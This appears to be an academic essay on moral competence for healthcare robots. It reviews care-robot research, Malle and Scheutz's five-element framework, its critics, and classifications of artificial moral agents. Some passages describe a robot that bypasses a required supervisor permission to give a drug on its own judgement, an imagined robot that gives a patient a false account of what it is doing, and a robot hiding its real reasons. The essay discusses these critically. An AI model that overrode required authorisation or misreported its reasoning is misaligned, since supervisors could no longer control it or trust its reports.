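# Morally competent robots in healthcare: definitions, the difference between imitation and response, and what they require of a design

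## Care robots and the moral decisions they meet

A care robot is a robot that helps care for patients, or for older or disabled people, in hospitals, care homes or private homes. Engineers have worked on such machines since the 1980s, usually because the number of old people is growing faster than the number of people available to look after them. In *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare*, Khaksar, Saplacan and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 research projects from 2008 to 2021, most of them European. A typical robot stood about a metre tall, moved around the home, and carried a camera, a laser scanner and a microphone. Depending on the project, it could give reminders, detect falls, monitor the user's health or support the user's movement.

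Care work puts robots in situations where a person's safety, wishes, privacy and comfort conflict. If no human is controlling the robot, it still has to do one thing or another.

### What care robots do in 2026

Reminding is the simplest of the jobs. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a trial in Durham, New Hampshire, where a university laboratory runs a wheeled robot in the apartment of Brian and Brenda Marquis. Brian Marquis has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash in 2012. Several times a day, the robot reminds him about medication, lunch, water or exercise. For exercise, it asks him a yes-or-no question and plays a workout video on its screen if he says yes. The robot looks something like a coat rack, and its makers kept it simple on purpose. Humanoid robots are still far from useful in most homes, and one that trips could injure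 a person who has trouble moving out of the way.

People also want robots to fetch things. *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper* examines how older people and caregivers regard a small talking humanoid. Many participants were more willing to accept a robot that brings tea, picks things up and gives reminders than one that keeps them company. One imagined being bedridden at home and asking it for a glass of water. According to *Nurses’ Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, developers want hospital robots to do similar errands, such as transporting medication, supplies and laundry, and also to help collect patient data and take over some of the lifting.

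Lifting is much harder. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) reports the first bed-to-wheelchair transfer that a humanoid robot completed without human intervention. The robot moved a 15 kg medical mannequin. Its joints can bear at most about 35 kg, which rules out nearly every adult patient. It replayed a motion from simulation and did not correct for anything that happened during the transfer.

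Care homes have mostly bought sensors. Japan has subsidised care robotics for more than a decade, paying up to 1 million yen for each machine that lifts or bathes people and up to 300,000 yen for each other device. In October 2025 the Care Work Foundation, a Japanese public body, asked 8,955 care providers what they used. Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) reports that 66.7% of residential homes used a bed sensor every day and 9.1% used a robotic transfer aid. Across all types of care service, only 1.0% made daily use of a robot that talks with residents. A bed sensor is hardly a robot in the ordinary sense, but it does the monitoring part of a care robot's job, and somebody still has to decide who receives which information from it.

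Much of the recent research on care robots concerns conversation. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviews care robots that run on foundation models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of data and then put to many uses. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which produces text that a speech synthesiser can turn into speech. The review does not state how many studies it covers, but its table of examples cites 17. Five of these concern open-ended conversation and four concern coaching or therapy. In two, robots administer cognitive tests or estimate their results. In another three, systems pass information between patients and clinicians, and in the last three, the model interprets commands or preferences for physical help such as feeding. The settings include private homes, senior residences, hospitals,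 laboratories and pure simulation.

Most of these systems add a language model to an existing robot and leave its movement software largely unchanged, so they talk fluently but do rather little. Qiu and colleagues conclude that foundation models have expanded what care robots can say much more than what they can perceive, handle or decide. A robot may therefore be able to discuss a missed pill at length while detecting very little about the state of the person who missed it.

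The field is young by other measures too. In a geriatric day-care unit, a robot's usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100 as its developers refined it and added a language model, but that score still leaves plenty of room for frustration. In another deployment, the software failed to interpret 47% of users' inputs with any confidence and fell back on safe replies. Qiu and colleagues value that figure because so few teams publish one. Researchers have also often tested these robots on people who are not the intended users, such as non-disabled adults for a feeding robot.

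Social robots without foundation models have a longer but modest record. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised studies with 2,476 participants, covering seven kinds of outcome. Only neuropsychiatric symptoms showed a statistically significant improvement, and it lost significance in five of the six reanalyses that each left out one study. Kim and Jeon judge that the evidence does not yet support routine clinical adoption. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults*, found 59 studies of humanoids, 15 of them in long-term care facilities, seven in hospitals and only six in private homes. Of the 55 that reported a duration, 30 lasted a week or less, which is probably too short to show whether someone will still tolerate a robot's reminders in the third month.

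### Moral decisions inside ordinary tasks

Even a reminder, one of the ordinary jobs on this list, can involve moral decisions. The robot has to prompt often enough to be noticed without nagging. When Brian Marquis says yes to exercise, the robot's next step is obvious, but after a no it could drop the matter, ask again in an hour, or tell his wife. Each option settles, in a small way, how far anyone may press him about how he spends his afternoon. Dementia makes the decision harder, because a no might express a preference or might come from confusion.

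When a patient misses a dose, the question is whether the robot should report it. Telling a nurse may protect the patient's health, but it may also reveal something she wanted to keep private. People differ a great deal about this. In *Machine Ethics in Care*, the philosopher Misselhorn (2024) asks how often and how obtrusively a robot should intervene when the person it looks after has stopped moving. Someone worried about their health might welcome the interruption, while someone who prizes independence might find it maddening. They might also disagree about constant medical monitoring with reports to a hospital. Misselhorn suggests that some users might decide to keep their robot off the internet altogether.

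A robot's camera also raises questions of privacy. If a robot finds a woman undressed on her bathroom floor, video would help an ambulance crew judge how badly she is hurt, but it would also show her undressed to strangers. *Living with a robot at home* includes a milder case from a Canadian study of telepresence robots, which let a distant person see, hear and talk through a camera and screen. A relative started a video call while a staff member was caring for a resident. Staff made sure the call respected the resident's privacy, and the relative watched and thanked them afterwards. The call went well because a person in the room judged what the camera should see. A robot that handled such calls alone would need a substitute for that judgement.

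These decisions can also call for tact. One nursing-home resident in the Pepper study wanted the robot to notice when someone who cannot stand unaided is getting up, and to ask, "Did you forget the walker?" The robot can warn the person this way and still leave them the choice, which it could not do by blocking their way.

Even lifting has a moral side, as simulations by Miller and colleagues show. They compared their method with a simpler one that based the reward for transport (the score that the software learns to increase) only on the person's distance from the wheelchair. On the longer route to the chair, the simpler method succeeded in one training run out of five. In another run the robot carried the simulated person upside-down by the ankles, and in two it launched the person into the air. Distance does not measure comfort or dignity, so designers have to account for them separately.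 The full method rewarded transport only while the robot stayed close to the person, and the engineers chose points of contact that would make the transfer more comfortable.

### Norms, values and the four principles

A norm is a shared expectation about what one should or should not do in a given context. For example, nurses are expected to knock before entering a patient's room and not to discuss a diagnosis in front of visitors. A value is something a person or community considers important, such as privacy or health. Norms often serve values, as knocking serves privacy. A moral reason is a moral consideration for or against a particular act. The pain a patient will feel without her tablet is a reason to remind her to take it, but her recent request for an hour's quiet is a reason to wait. Reasons differ in weight, and they can change within the hour even when the norms stay the same.

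Medical ethicists commonly work with four principles. Respect for autonomy means accepting and supporting the decisions people make about their own lives. Nonmaleficence means causing no harm, and beneficence means preventing or relieving harm and providing benefits. Justice concerns fairness between people, for instance in how a ward divides its nurses' time among patients. One well-known proposal for care robots uses only the first three, perhaps because a robot in a private home usually looks after one person. The principles are not ranked, so when two of them conflict, a further judgement is needed about which matters more in that case.

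Machine ethics studies whether and how machines can take moral considerations into account in what they do, and whether it would be good if they did. It concerns the choices a robot itself makes when none of the people who build and use it are there. Ethical rules for those people are a separate subject, covering matters such as what a manufacturer should test and whose consent a care home needs before putting a camera in a bedroom.

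The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because designers can often settle a question in advance. Miller and colleagues did this with comfort, which left their robot no decision to make. A designer could treat medication the same way and build a device that always calls the doctor after three refusals. Misselhorn discusses rigid devices of this sort. Their problem is that they respond the same way whether the patient is refusing a vitamin pill or a heart drug, and whether the patient has thought the matter through or has not understood the question.

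### The refused antibiotic

For example, a care robot may work in the home of a patient who is physically frail but mentally competent, meaning that she understands her illness, the treatment, and what may happen without it. Her doctor has prescribed an antibiotic to prevent complications. The robot brings it to her at the right time, but she refuses to take it.

In the version Misselhorn discusses, the caregiver is a human nurse, the patient refuses the drug on religious grounds, and the likely complications are not too serious. A robot in the nurse's place could do three things. It could accept the refusal, which respects the patient's autonomy but leaves her at some risk and without the benefit of the drug. It could try to persuade her by repeating the doctor's reasons or asking about hers. Persuasion falls well short of force, but continuing to insist after a competent adult has decided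 still compromises her autonomy to some degree. Or it could notify someone, which brings in a human who can judge the situation but also discloses information about her health. How much it discloses depends on whom the robot notifies. Her doctor already knows about the prescription, but telling her daughter might reveal an illness the daughter may not know about.

Some machine ethicists have scored such options numerically, duty by duty. Choosing between them is difficult because the right answer depends so much on details. If the patient has forgotten what the tablet is for, a short explanation is enough. If the drug makes her sick, more persuasion doesn't address the problem, and she may want the robot to call the doctor. If she has already explained her religious objection twice, encouraging her a third time is disrespectful. If the infection has become dangerous, or a fever has left her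 confused, her refusal carries less weight than it did the day before. In all these cases, the robot might register the same two facts, that she said no and that she didn't touch the tablet.

Current safety measures help little with these decisions. Qiu and colleagues found that developers commonly instruct the language model not to give medical advice, or restrict what it may recommend. Some systems write up a patient's symptoms for a clinician to review. These precautions are sensible, but an instruction to avoid medical advice does not settle whether the robot should call the doctor, and few of the studies in the review specify when a caregiver or clinician should step in.

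What would a robot have to do to handle this refusal well? A good nurse would probably manage it, and a robot that had learned from the conduct of thousands of good nurses might use the same words and tone. Would that be enough, or must the robot also recognize what matters to this patient and change course when that changes? Depending on the answer, should designers build a more faithful imitation of the nurse, a machine that can follow the patient's reasons, or a simpler device that calls a human sooner?

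## Moral competence as a set of abilities

Psychologists used the term moral competence for people long before anyone applied it to robots. In 1964 Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who studied how moral reasoning develops, defined it as the ability to make judgements and decisions based on internal moral principles, and to act in accordance with those judgements. This wording follows the philosopher André Schmiljun (2017) in *Robot Morality*. A nurse who believes that a competent patient may refuse an antibiotic, but keeps pressing her to take it because the ward is busy, fails the second half of this definition. The definition does not require the principles to be good, so a nurse whose only principle is to do whatever the doctor says could meet it.

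The psychologist Georg Lind, in *Moral competence and the democratic way of living*, adds the ability to solve conflicts through discussion without fear, rather than through violence or power. He later ruled out deceit as well. On his account, crushing the antibiotic into the patient's yoghurt would be morally incompetent even if it cured her.

Nursing researchers start their definitions of moral competence with feelings. *Factors contributing to the promotion of moral competence in nursing* quotes a definition by Jormsri and colleagues in which a nurse recognises how her feelings influence what is good or bad in a situation, reflects on them, decides, and then acts to bring about "the highest level of benefit for patients". *How nurses’ moral competence can be supported* divides moral competence into affective, cognitive and behavioural dimensions. According to *Analysis of self-evaluated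 ethical competence of midwifery students*, the affective dimension is moral perception, which means noticing a moral issue, partly through emotions such as sympathy. In moral judgement, the person then rates the possible actions as good or bad against established norms and values.

A robot without emotions fails the first part of this definition. The more recent *How to Promote the Development of Nurses’ Moral Competence* lists ethical sensitivity, knowledge, reflection, decision-making, action and behaviour, and doesn't mention feelings by name. If sensitivity only means reliably detecting that something is morally at stake, a machine might have it.

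### From four components to five elements

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, have adapted the concept for robots in a series of papers since 2014, partly with money from the US Office of Naval Research. They understand a competence as a capacity to deal adequately with certain tasks. They list the capacities that ordinary people expect of one another, and don't try to establish what "true" moral competence is. They assume that people will expect at least some of these capacities from any robot that works with them, helps them or looks after them.

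This makes the question partly empirical, since psychologists can find out what people expect. But people can expect the wrong things. If most patients expected a nurse to defer to their families, deference would count as part of competence under this method.

Malle and Scheutz's account of moral competence has changed much less in content than in the number of components. *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) listed four: norms together with the language for talking about them, moral cognition and affect, moral decision making and action, and moral communication. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) made the language a separate component, which gives five. *Integrating Robot Ethics and Machine Morality* (Malle, 2016) kept the five and described them in more detail. *Learning How to Behave* (Malle and Scheutz)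 later grouped them into two constituents (norms and vocabulary) and three activities (judgement, action and communication).

### A system of norms

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) give the most exact account of the first element in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*. They define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, action A in context C, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. Queueing for coffee is a norm because people both do it and demand it of others, whereas putting milk in coffee is only a widespread preference because nobody demands it. To comply with a norm, an agent has to know that both conditions hold and follow the instruction because of them, so a robot that stays out of a patient's bathroom because its map marks the doorway as too narrow is not complying with a norm of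 privacy.

Norms have three properties that make them difficult to program.

- They are specific to a context. Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms they named applied to only one scene. People recognise a context from the place, the time of day, who is present in what role, and what everyone is trying to do. Olson, in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, gives the example of a voice assistant that does not know that, or why, it shouldn't announce the weather while its owner is asleep.
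- People update them continuously, by watching what others expect, what they punish and how reliably they comply. A new nurse soon learns which of the ward's written rules the staff actually keep.
- They form flexible hierarchies. Concrete rules (knock before entering) serve broader principles (be polite to patients), which serve values (respect). Within each level some norms matter more than others, and the context can change the order. Knocking normally matters more than saving a few seconds, but not when the patient has just fallen behind the door.

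The 2019 paper represents the demand for an action in a context as a number from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed), with values in between for actions that people merely suggest or frown upon. A confidence interval around the number represents how widely people follow the norm. When two norms conflict, the robot looks for the course of action with the lowest total penalty for violations. The penalty is higher for breaking a stronger norm and for breaking any norm for longer.

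The robot then has to use these values in planning. Prescriptions give it goals, prohibitions stop a plan, and permissions leave its existing goals in place. Checking every possible plan against every norm would take too much computation, so Malle and colleagues suggest that the robot first compare its intended goal with the short list of things it is supposed to do in that context, and ask a human if the goal isn't on the list.

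Recognising the context is a large part of the difficulty. In 2015 Malle and Scheutz thought that AI could already achieve the necessary capacities in a restricted setting, such as home care for old people. Four years later, they and Bello judged that the machines of the time could not recognise the relations that define a context, such as who is doing what to whom and in what role. Current models describe scenes much better, but the care robots that Qiu and colleagues reviewed in 2026 still perceived far less than they could talk about.

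Learning the norms is probably harder. People who obey a prohibition usually do nothing visible. A robot could follow nurses for a month, never see one read out a diagnosis in front of visitors, and still not learn that this is forbidden. People rarely praise ordinary compliance, and a robot shouldn't learn by trial and error what it may do to patients. An algorithm that only learns the best action for each situation can't distinguish a norm from a habit. It also can't recognise that two norms conflict, because it doesn't represent either of them.

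Malle's view of how robots should acquire norms changed somewhat between 2016 and 2019. In 2016 he called it pointless to preprogram a whole network of norms, and imagined people raising robots more or less as they raise children. By 2019 he and his co-authors preferred to give a robot a starting set of legal, moral and social norms and let it learn the rest from instruction, observation and disapproval. Schmiljun asks whose norms designers should give the robot. Malle and his co-authors would choose the norms for the robot's role in its particular community. That helps, but a city hospital may contain several communities that disagree about, for example, whether a daughter should hear her mother's diagnosis before her mother does.

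### Moral vocabulary, judgement and blame

The second element, moral vocabulary, covers words for norms ("fair", "obligation"), for violations ("reckless", "knowingly") and for responses to violations ("blame", "excuse", "forgive"). A robot should notice when people use such words, since they often mark a morally significant situation, and be able to use some itself. Because the full vocabulary is enormous, Malle suggests starting with typical examples. He describes a study in which 300 people rated 28 verbs of criticism on 12 properties. The verbs differed mostly along two dimensions, how intense the criticism is and whether the critic directs it at the offender. Designers could choose a few verbs for each combination of these two dimensions.

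Schmiljun doubts that a robot needs human words, since binary code is more precise. But patients don't speak binary code, and a robot has to understand an accusation to answer it. He makes a better point when he asks how anyone could guarantee that the robot uses the words as people do. Large language models have made fluency the easiest part of the framework, but a model may use the word "consent" correctly in conversation while nothing in the robot's movement software depends on whether the patient has consented. A robot that listens for moral words would also miss a good deal, such as a patient saying "I've had enough", which contains no term from the list.

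Moral cognition, the third element, starts with detecting that something has violated a norm. Suppose a patient's call light stays on for half an hour. Noticing that this is bad requires fairly little thought, but blaming the nurse requires much more, because people consider what she contributed to the event and whether she acted intentionally. If she ignored the light on purpose, they look for her reasons, and may find that she was resuscitating the man in the next bed. If she didn't see it, they ask whether she could have prevented the lapse and whether she should have.

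A single phrase can determine whether people judge an act to be intentional. In Malle and Scheutz's example, a woman takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying, and about 75% of people judge this to be intentional. Learning that she was homeless and needed a shirt confirms the judgement, while learning that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room reverses it. To follow this reasoning, a robot must divide what it sees or hears into events, work out causes, infer intentions and consider what might have happened instead.

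Malle and Scheutz include affect in this element, but they argue that a robot doesn't need to feel anything to judge. People can make moral judgements with little emotion, and researchers have found no compelling evidence that emotion is necessary for them. Schmiljun objects that Malle gives emotion too little attention, and cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on how much human judgement is intuitive and emotional. But that work concerns how people usually judge, and doesn't establish that a judgement reached another way must be worse. Malle and Scheutz do see a problem with how a robot expresses its judgements. If it announces in a flat voice that someone "deserves a significant amount of blame" for hitting a child, listeners may reasonably feel that something is wrong with the robot.

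### Deciding without free will or felt empathy

Someone can recognise norm violations and still act badly. Malle and Scheutz point out that young children detect many violations before they can work the same norms into their own plans. The fourth element, moral decision making and action, therefore requires reasoned choice. The robot represents the problem and its options, looks for relevant information, weighs values and probabilities, and chooses an action that it can revise if it learns something new. Malle and Scheutz distinguish this from imitating behaviour that happens to conform to norms.

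Some philosophers think that reasoned choice requires free will, and that robots are therefore incapable of it. Malle and Scheutz reply with findings that ordinary people understand free will as a capacity to choose and to act intentionally, relatively free of constraints. A robot that uses knowledge about the world to pursue its goals has this capacity. They also argue that blame serves to give an offender reasons not to repeat the offence, so it can only work on a robot that takes criticism into account in its next choice. The robot must be able to learn, but it does not need metaphysical freedom. This is convincing as an account of how people will treat robots, but it will not satisfy a philosopher who thinks that blame must be deserved. That dispute is more about moral agency than moral competence.

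Malle and Scheutz make a similar argument about empathy. In people, feeling another's pain counteracts selfishness, but a robot without selfish desires has nothing to counteract, so its goals could conform to the norms from the start. If it reduces people's pain by carefully considering their situation and emotional states, they write, few would insist that it isn't acting morally. This seems plausible, though they offer no survey to support it.

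Empathy has at least two other uses. It creates trust, as Malle acknowledges. A robot would have to earn that trust by behaving as caring people do, attending to someone, giving her priority and helping her. He thinks such conduct could be real care rather than a pretence of it. Empathy also helps people learn what others are feeling, a use he discusses less. A nurse who winces when a patient moves has learned something about how much it hurts. A robot without felt empathy has to get the same information from a face, a voice or a chart, so it needs better perception.

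### Explaining itself, and being competent in part

Malle and Scheutz add communication as a fifth element because people use morality mainly to regulate one another's behaviour, and they can only do that by communicating. A competent robot can express moral criticism, refuse an immoral order and explain its own conduct. For an intentional act, people expect reasons that justify it ("I called the doctor because you were short of breath"). For an accident, they expect causes that excuse it ("the wheel caught on the rug"), and they want to know how the robot could have prevented it. The robot must also sometimes withhold criticism, because most people will probably see it as a subordinate, and subordinates often can't criticise openly unless someone's safety is at risk.

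To explain a choice truthfully, the robot needs a record of how it made the choice, and must translate that record into beliefs and desires that a person can follow. Malle proposes that a robot could also anticipate objections before it acts. If it can find an explanation that people would accept, the action has passed a social test. This test is rather weak if the robot is persuasive, because it could then find an acceptable explanation for nearly any action. Schmiljun adds that a robot might hide its real reasons when some higher norm seems to require it. Malle hopes that truthful explanation will be the default for social robots, but a designer would have to ensure this.

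A robot need not have all of these abilities. Malle and Scheutz state that something may be able to judge but not decide, or to judge and decide but not communicate, and that each ability can come in degrees, as it does in children. A monitoring system that recognises when staff have left a patient waiting too long, and reports it to the head nurse, has some moral cognition but makes no decisions about care, and the staff of a ward may want nothing more from it. Malle and Scheutz suggest that people will treat a robot as a moral agent once it appears to have norms and at least one further element, but whether people would be right to do so is a separate question.

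### The request for morphine

In a 2014 interview with Brown University, Malle first raised the case of a cancer patient who begs a medical robot for more morphine. In his 2016 paper, the supervising doctor cannot be reached to approve the request. Malle calls the case a genuine dilemma and does not resolve it.

In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle describe a robot that looks after a largely immobile person at home. After a bad night, she is in excruciating pain and asks for medication. The robot has to keep her pain as low as possible, but it must also get permission from a remote supervisor before giving her any drug, and the wireless connection is down. It is therefore obliged both to give her the drug, because she is in pain, and to withhold it, because it has no permission.

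They consider one way out, using Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". The robot cannot obtain permission, so it has no obligation to obtain it. They then let the robot also drop the ban on giving drugs without permission, give the medication, and record its reasoning for the supervisor. This second step doesn't follow from Kant's principle, because the robot can refrain from giving the drug. Their case is also easier than the morphine case, because they stipulate that the drug is harmless and that the robot knows this, whereas too much morphine can stop a patient's breathing.

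On the cancer ward, the norm system has to supply the relevant norms and their order of priority. Relieving pain is a strong demand, and so is never giving an opioid without a doctor's order. Their priority may differ for a dying patient who has asked for comfort above all. Under the 2019 rule, the length of a violation also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each minute of severe pain has a weight of 1 and an unauthorised dose has a weight of 40. A robot that expects the doctor to be away for an hour gives the morphine, and one that expects her back in half an hour waits. The person who sets the weight at 40 therefore makes much of the decision in advance.

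Vocabulary lets the robot distinguish the patient's begging from an instruction or a complaint. If she says "you promised", it should recognise that she is accusing someone of breaking a commitment and find out whether anyone made one.

A robot uses moral cognition to identify what has gone wrong. The patient may be in pain because her illness has progressed, because a nurse missed the last dose, or because a pump has failed, and each cause requires a different response. The robot might also judge whether the doctor is to blame for being out of reach, which could matter for a report the next day but would not help the patient that night.

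Scheutz and Malle describe decision-making software they had begun to build. It checks each step of a plan against a list of impermissible actions and, if a step is on the list, searches for a permissible alternative. It uses a moral reasoning component only if it finds none, and that component may recommend an exception when not acting would be worse. In the hospital case, the search for alternatives would probably matter most. The robot could call another doctor, fetch the nurse on duty, check whether the chart already authorises an extra dose, or help the patient into a less painful position. A case that looks like a choice between two wrongs may have a third option that the description left out. If there is none, the decision depends on the moral reasoning component, and Scheutz and Malle do not specify how it should weigh pain against the risk of death.

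Finally, the robot has to talk to her. It should tell her what it is doing and how long it may take, preferably without sounding like a recorded announcement, and afterwards it should explain itself to the doctor. It may have more to explain than a human nurse would. Malle reports two experiments, with a total of 316 participants, about a human or robot who could save four people by sacrificing one. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the human 18.2 points of blame for doing nothing and the robot 31.8. For making the sacrifice, they gave the human 53.8 and the robot 40.6. A request for morphine is very different, but designers shouldn't assume that a robot that waits for authorisation will seem blameless.

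The framework therefore specifies what the robot must be able to do, but not whether it should give the drug. Malle accepts this, writing that in a real dilemma each option is often justified by some accepted norm, so the robot will be right from one perspective and wrong from another.

### Defining competence by its results

Someone who wants more than that could define moral competence by what comes out. In 2017 Scheutz himself described it as the ability to judge situations by moral principles and to "make morally and ethically sound decisions", a wording that Schmiljun (2019), in *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*, quotes. The nursing definition also ends in a result, the greatest benefit for patients. Kohlberg's criterion is different again, because an act can accord perfectly with the agent's principles and still turn out badly. (A further definition refers to the morally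 relevant considerations that an agent takes into account.)

Results are attractive because a hospital can count them without settling what goes on inside the machine. But someone has to decide which decisions are sound, and the morphine case is hard because reasonable people disagree about that. Results can also be right for bad reasons. A locked cabinet never dispenses morphine without authorisation, and on most nights that is the correct decision. Nobody would call the cabinet morally competent, because it would also withhold the morphine if the doctor had already approved the dose and someone had forgotten to enter the code.

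Conversely, a capable nurse may make a wrong decision because the chart contains an error. A definition based on results would count this against her competence, at least if applied to single cases. Over many varied cases, results should reflect abilities more closely, because a fixed response like the cabinet's will eventually fail. Results are good evidence of competence if the cases vary enough, but I would not put them in the definition, and neither do Malle and Scheutz in their main papers.

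### Elements that do not connect

Schmiljun mainly objects that combining a list of elements does not produce competence. In 2017 he compared the framework to a vending machine that dispenses a morally competent robot once all five elements are put in. In 2019 he argued that Malle and Scheutz treat the elements as separate objects that designers can swap or leave out at will. He prefers Lind's theory, in which moral behaviour has two inseparable aspects. Moral orientation consists of the principles a person prefers, and moral competence is the ability to apply them consistently, and with suitable distinctions, as situations change.

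This alternative differs less than it seems to from the account it would replace. Schmiljun matches the norm system to Lind's orientation, and decision making and moral cognition to Lind's competence. He thinks the two accounts can be merged, but leaves open how to turn moral orientation into algorithms. The objection is more interesting than the replacement, and we can test it with an imaginary robot.

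This robot on the cancer ward has all five elements of moral competence, but they are badly connected. Its norm system contains the right norms for every situation on the ward. It speaks well, assigns blame much as people do, plans its actions to keep norm violations few and minor, and gives clear explanations. However, its planner loads the norms only at the start of the shift. Later that day, the doctor changes the patient's care plan to put comfort first and authorises extra morphine. The norm system records the change, but the planner never receives it, so the robot refuses when the patient begs for morphine that night. When asked, it correctly says that a nurse who ignored such an order would be at fault. Because its language software has no access to the planner, the robot also tells the patient that it is doing everything it can because her comfort comes first.

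Each part might pass its own test, and the robot is plainly not competent. Against the framework as a checklist, then, Schmiljun is right.

Malle and Scheutz have a good reply, however, because they never describe the elements as independent. The norm system is a prerequisite for the others, a moral decision is one that norms guide, and a truthful explanation draws on the reasoning that led to the act. By those standards, the robot on the ward only appears to have the fourth and fifth elements, because its planner follows an outdated copy of the norms and its explanations are not about its own decisions. The objection also doesn't rule out partial competence, since the system that reports long waits to the head nurse lacks several elements but connects the ones it has.

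If, as the reply holds, having an element means having it in the right relation to the others, engineers can't certify the five elements one by one and then assemble them. They would have to change one fact, such as the doctor's order, and check that the robot's judgement, action and explanation all change with it. This matters for existing robots because most teams in Qiu and colleagues' review added a language model and left the movement software alone, which can easily produce a robot that explains one thing and does another.

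## Moral competence and moral agency

If engineers repaired that robot so that its judgement, actions and explanations all followed the doctor's latest order, it might have every ability on Malle and Scheutz's list. They prefer to talk about competence because a machine can have it in part, but moral agency seems to involve accountability as well. Himma (2009), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, considers it fairly uncontroversial that anything subject to moral standards is accountable for its behaviour under them. A nurse who withholds pain relief for no good reason has to answer for it. If the repaired robot did the same, its owner could switch it off or return it to the manufacturer, but neither would hold the robot to account.

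People disagree about whether a robot can be morally competent without being a moral agent. Often they agree about what the robot can do but mean different things by "agent".

### From a pill dispenser to a nurse

The most widely used classification comes from the American philosopher James Moor. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), defines them as follows:

- An ethical impact agent does things that have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
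- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine pays out the right amount and often limits daily withdrawals.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent also makes ethical judgements and can often justify them, but in addition it has consciousness, free will and intentionality. (Intentionality here means that its mental states are about something, as a nurse's worry is about her patient.) Normal adult humans are the standard example.

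Moor thinks that engineers should aim for explicit agents, which would act from ethical principles and not merely in accordance with them. He sees no need for consciousness, since a chess program plays well without it if it gets the right information and processes it properly. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, while a patient, her daughter and her doctor may disagree about the best response to a refused antibiotic.

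Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, use two dimensions instead of four classes: autonomy, in the engineer's sense of acting without a human operator, and ethical sensitivity, or how far the system takes account of what is morally at stake. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, illustrates these dimensions with everyday objects. A hammer has neither. A child safety lock has no autonomy but has a little ethical sensitivity, which comes entirely from its designers. Wallach and Allen call this operational morality. Functional morality requires a machine that can itself assess and respond to moral challenges. Full moral agency is at the top of both dimensions.

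| | Kind of agent (Moor) | Autonomy | Ethical sensitivity | Level (Wallach and Allen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked pill dispenser | Implicit | Almost none | Slight, all from the design | Operational |
| Reminder robot that follows a schedule | Implicit | Moderate | Slight | Between operational and functional |
| Reminder robot that weighs a refusal | Explicit, within one job | Moderate | Moderate | Functional |
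| Nurse | Full | High | High | Full |

The robot in Brian Marquis's apartment seems to belong in the second row. Its place on Wallach and Allen's scale is uncertain, because they count even an autopilot as functionally moral on the basis of its autonomy, though an autopilot has hardly any ethical sensitivity. Misselhorn infers that functional morality in their sense doesn't always involve agency. She also doubts that a watch or a cash machine deserves to be called an agent, and Wandmacher (2016) argues in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* that only full ethical agents do.

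The boundary between the two reminder robots is also blurred. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) concedes that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. An example in Scheutz's *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* shows why. A designer patches a robot's rules by forbidding one wrong action after another, until the robot meets a situation in which every option, even doing nothing, is forbidden. Scheutz concludes that patches are not enough, and that the robot needs to represent obligations and values and weigh them against each other, as an explicit agent would.

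Few existing robots get that far. Winfield and colleagues built one that stops other robots, standing in for people, from driving into a hole, and called it minimally ethical. When two needed rescuing, it sometimes switched back and forth between them because it had no way to decide which to save first. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, suggests that it is closer to a cash machine than to an explicit agent, since it handles one kind of situation, can't justify its decisions, and acts on preferences that its programmers set. By that standard, a robot that could weigh what to do when a patient refuses tablets, but could weigh nothing else, would also fall short, though it might still be all that a ward needs.

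### Agents without minds

Some philosophers require much less of a moral agent. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) say an agent must be interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). A reminder robot is interactive if it stops talking when the patient says no, autonomous if it can start a reminder when nobody has spoken to it, and adaptable if a week of refusals leads it to remind her less often. On their account, such a robot is a moral agent if its actions can also do good or evil. It doesn't need free will, mental states or responsibility, so animals and organisations can qualify too.

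Whether something is an agent depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, which is the set of features that an observer chooses to describe. The patient sees a robot that has changed its behavior, while the engineer sees a fixed procedure that lengthens the interval between reminders when the patient refuses. At the engineer's level, the robot isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent. To evaluate an agent, Floridi and Sanders set a threshold on its observable features. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold were four reminders an hour, a robot that gave a fifth reminder once in ten years would be evil. Few people would use the word that way, but a hospital could check the robot's log for violations.

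In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) objects to the autonomy condition by pointing out that tornadoes also operate without human help. But a tornado doesn't revise its own rules, so it would fail the test of adaptability. Her better objection is that we want to know who the moral agents are largely so that we know whom to hold responsible, and this definition deliberately leaves responsibility out.

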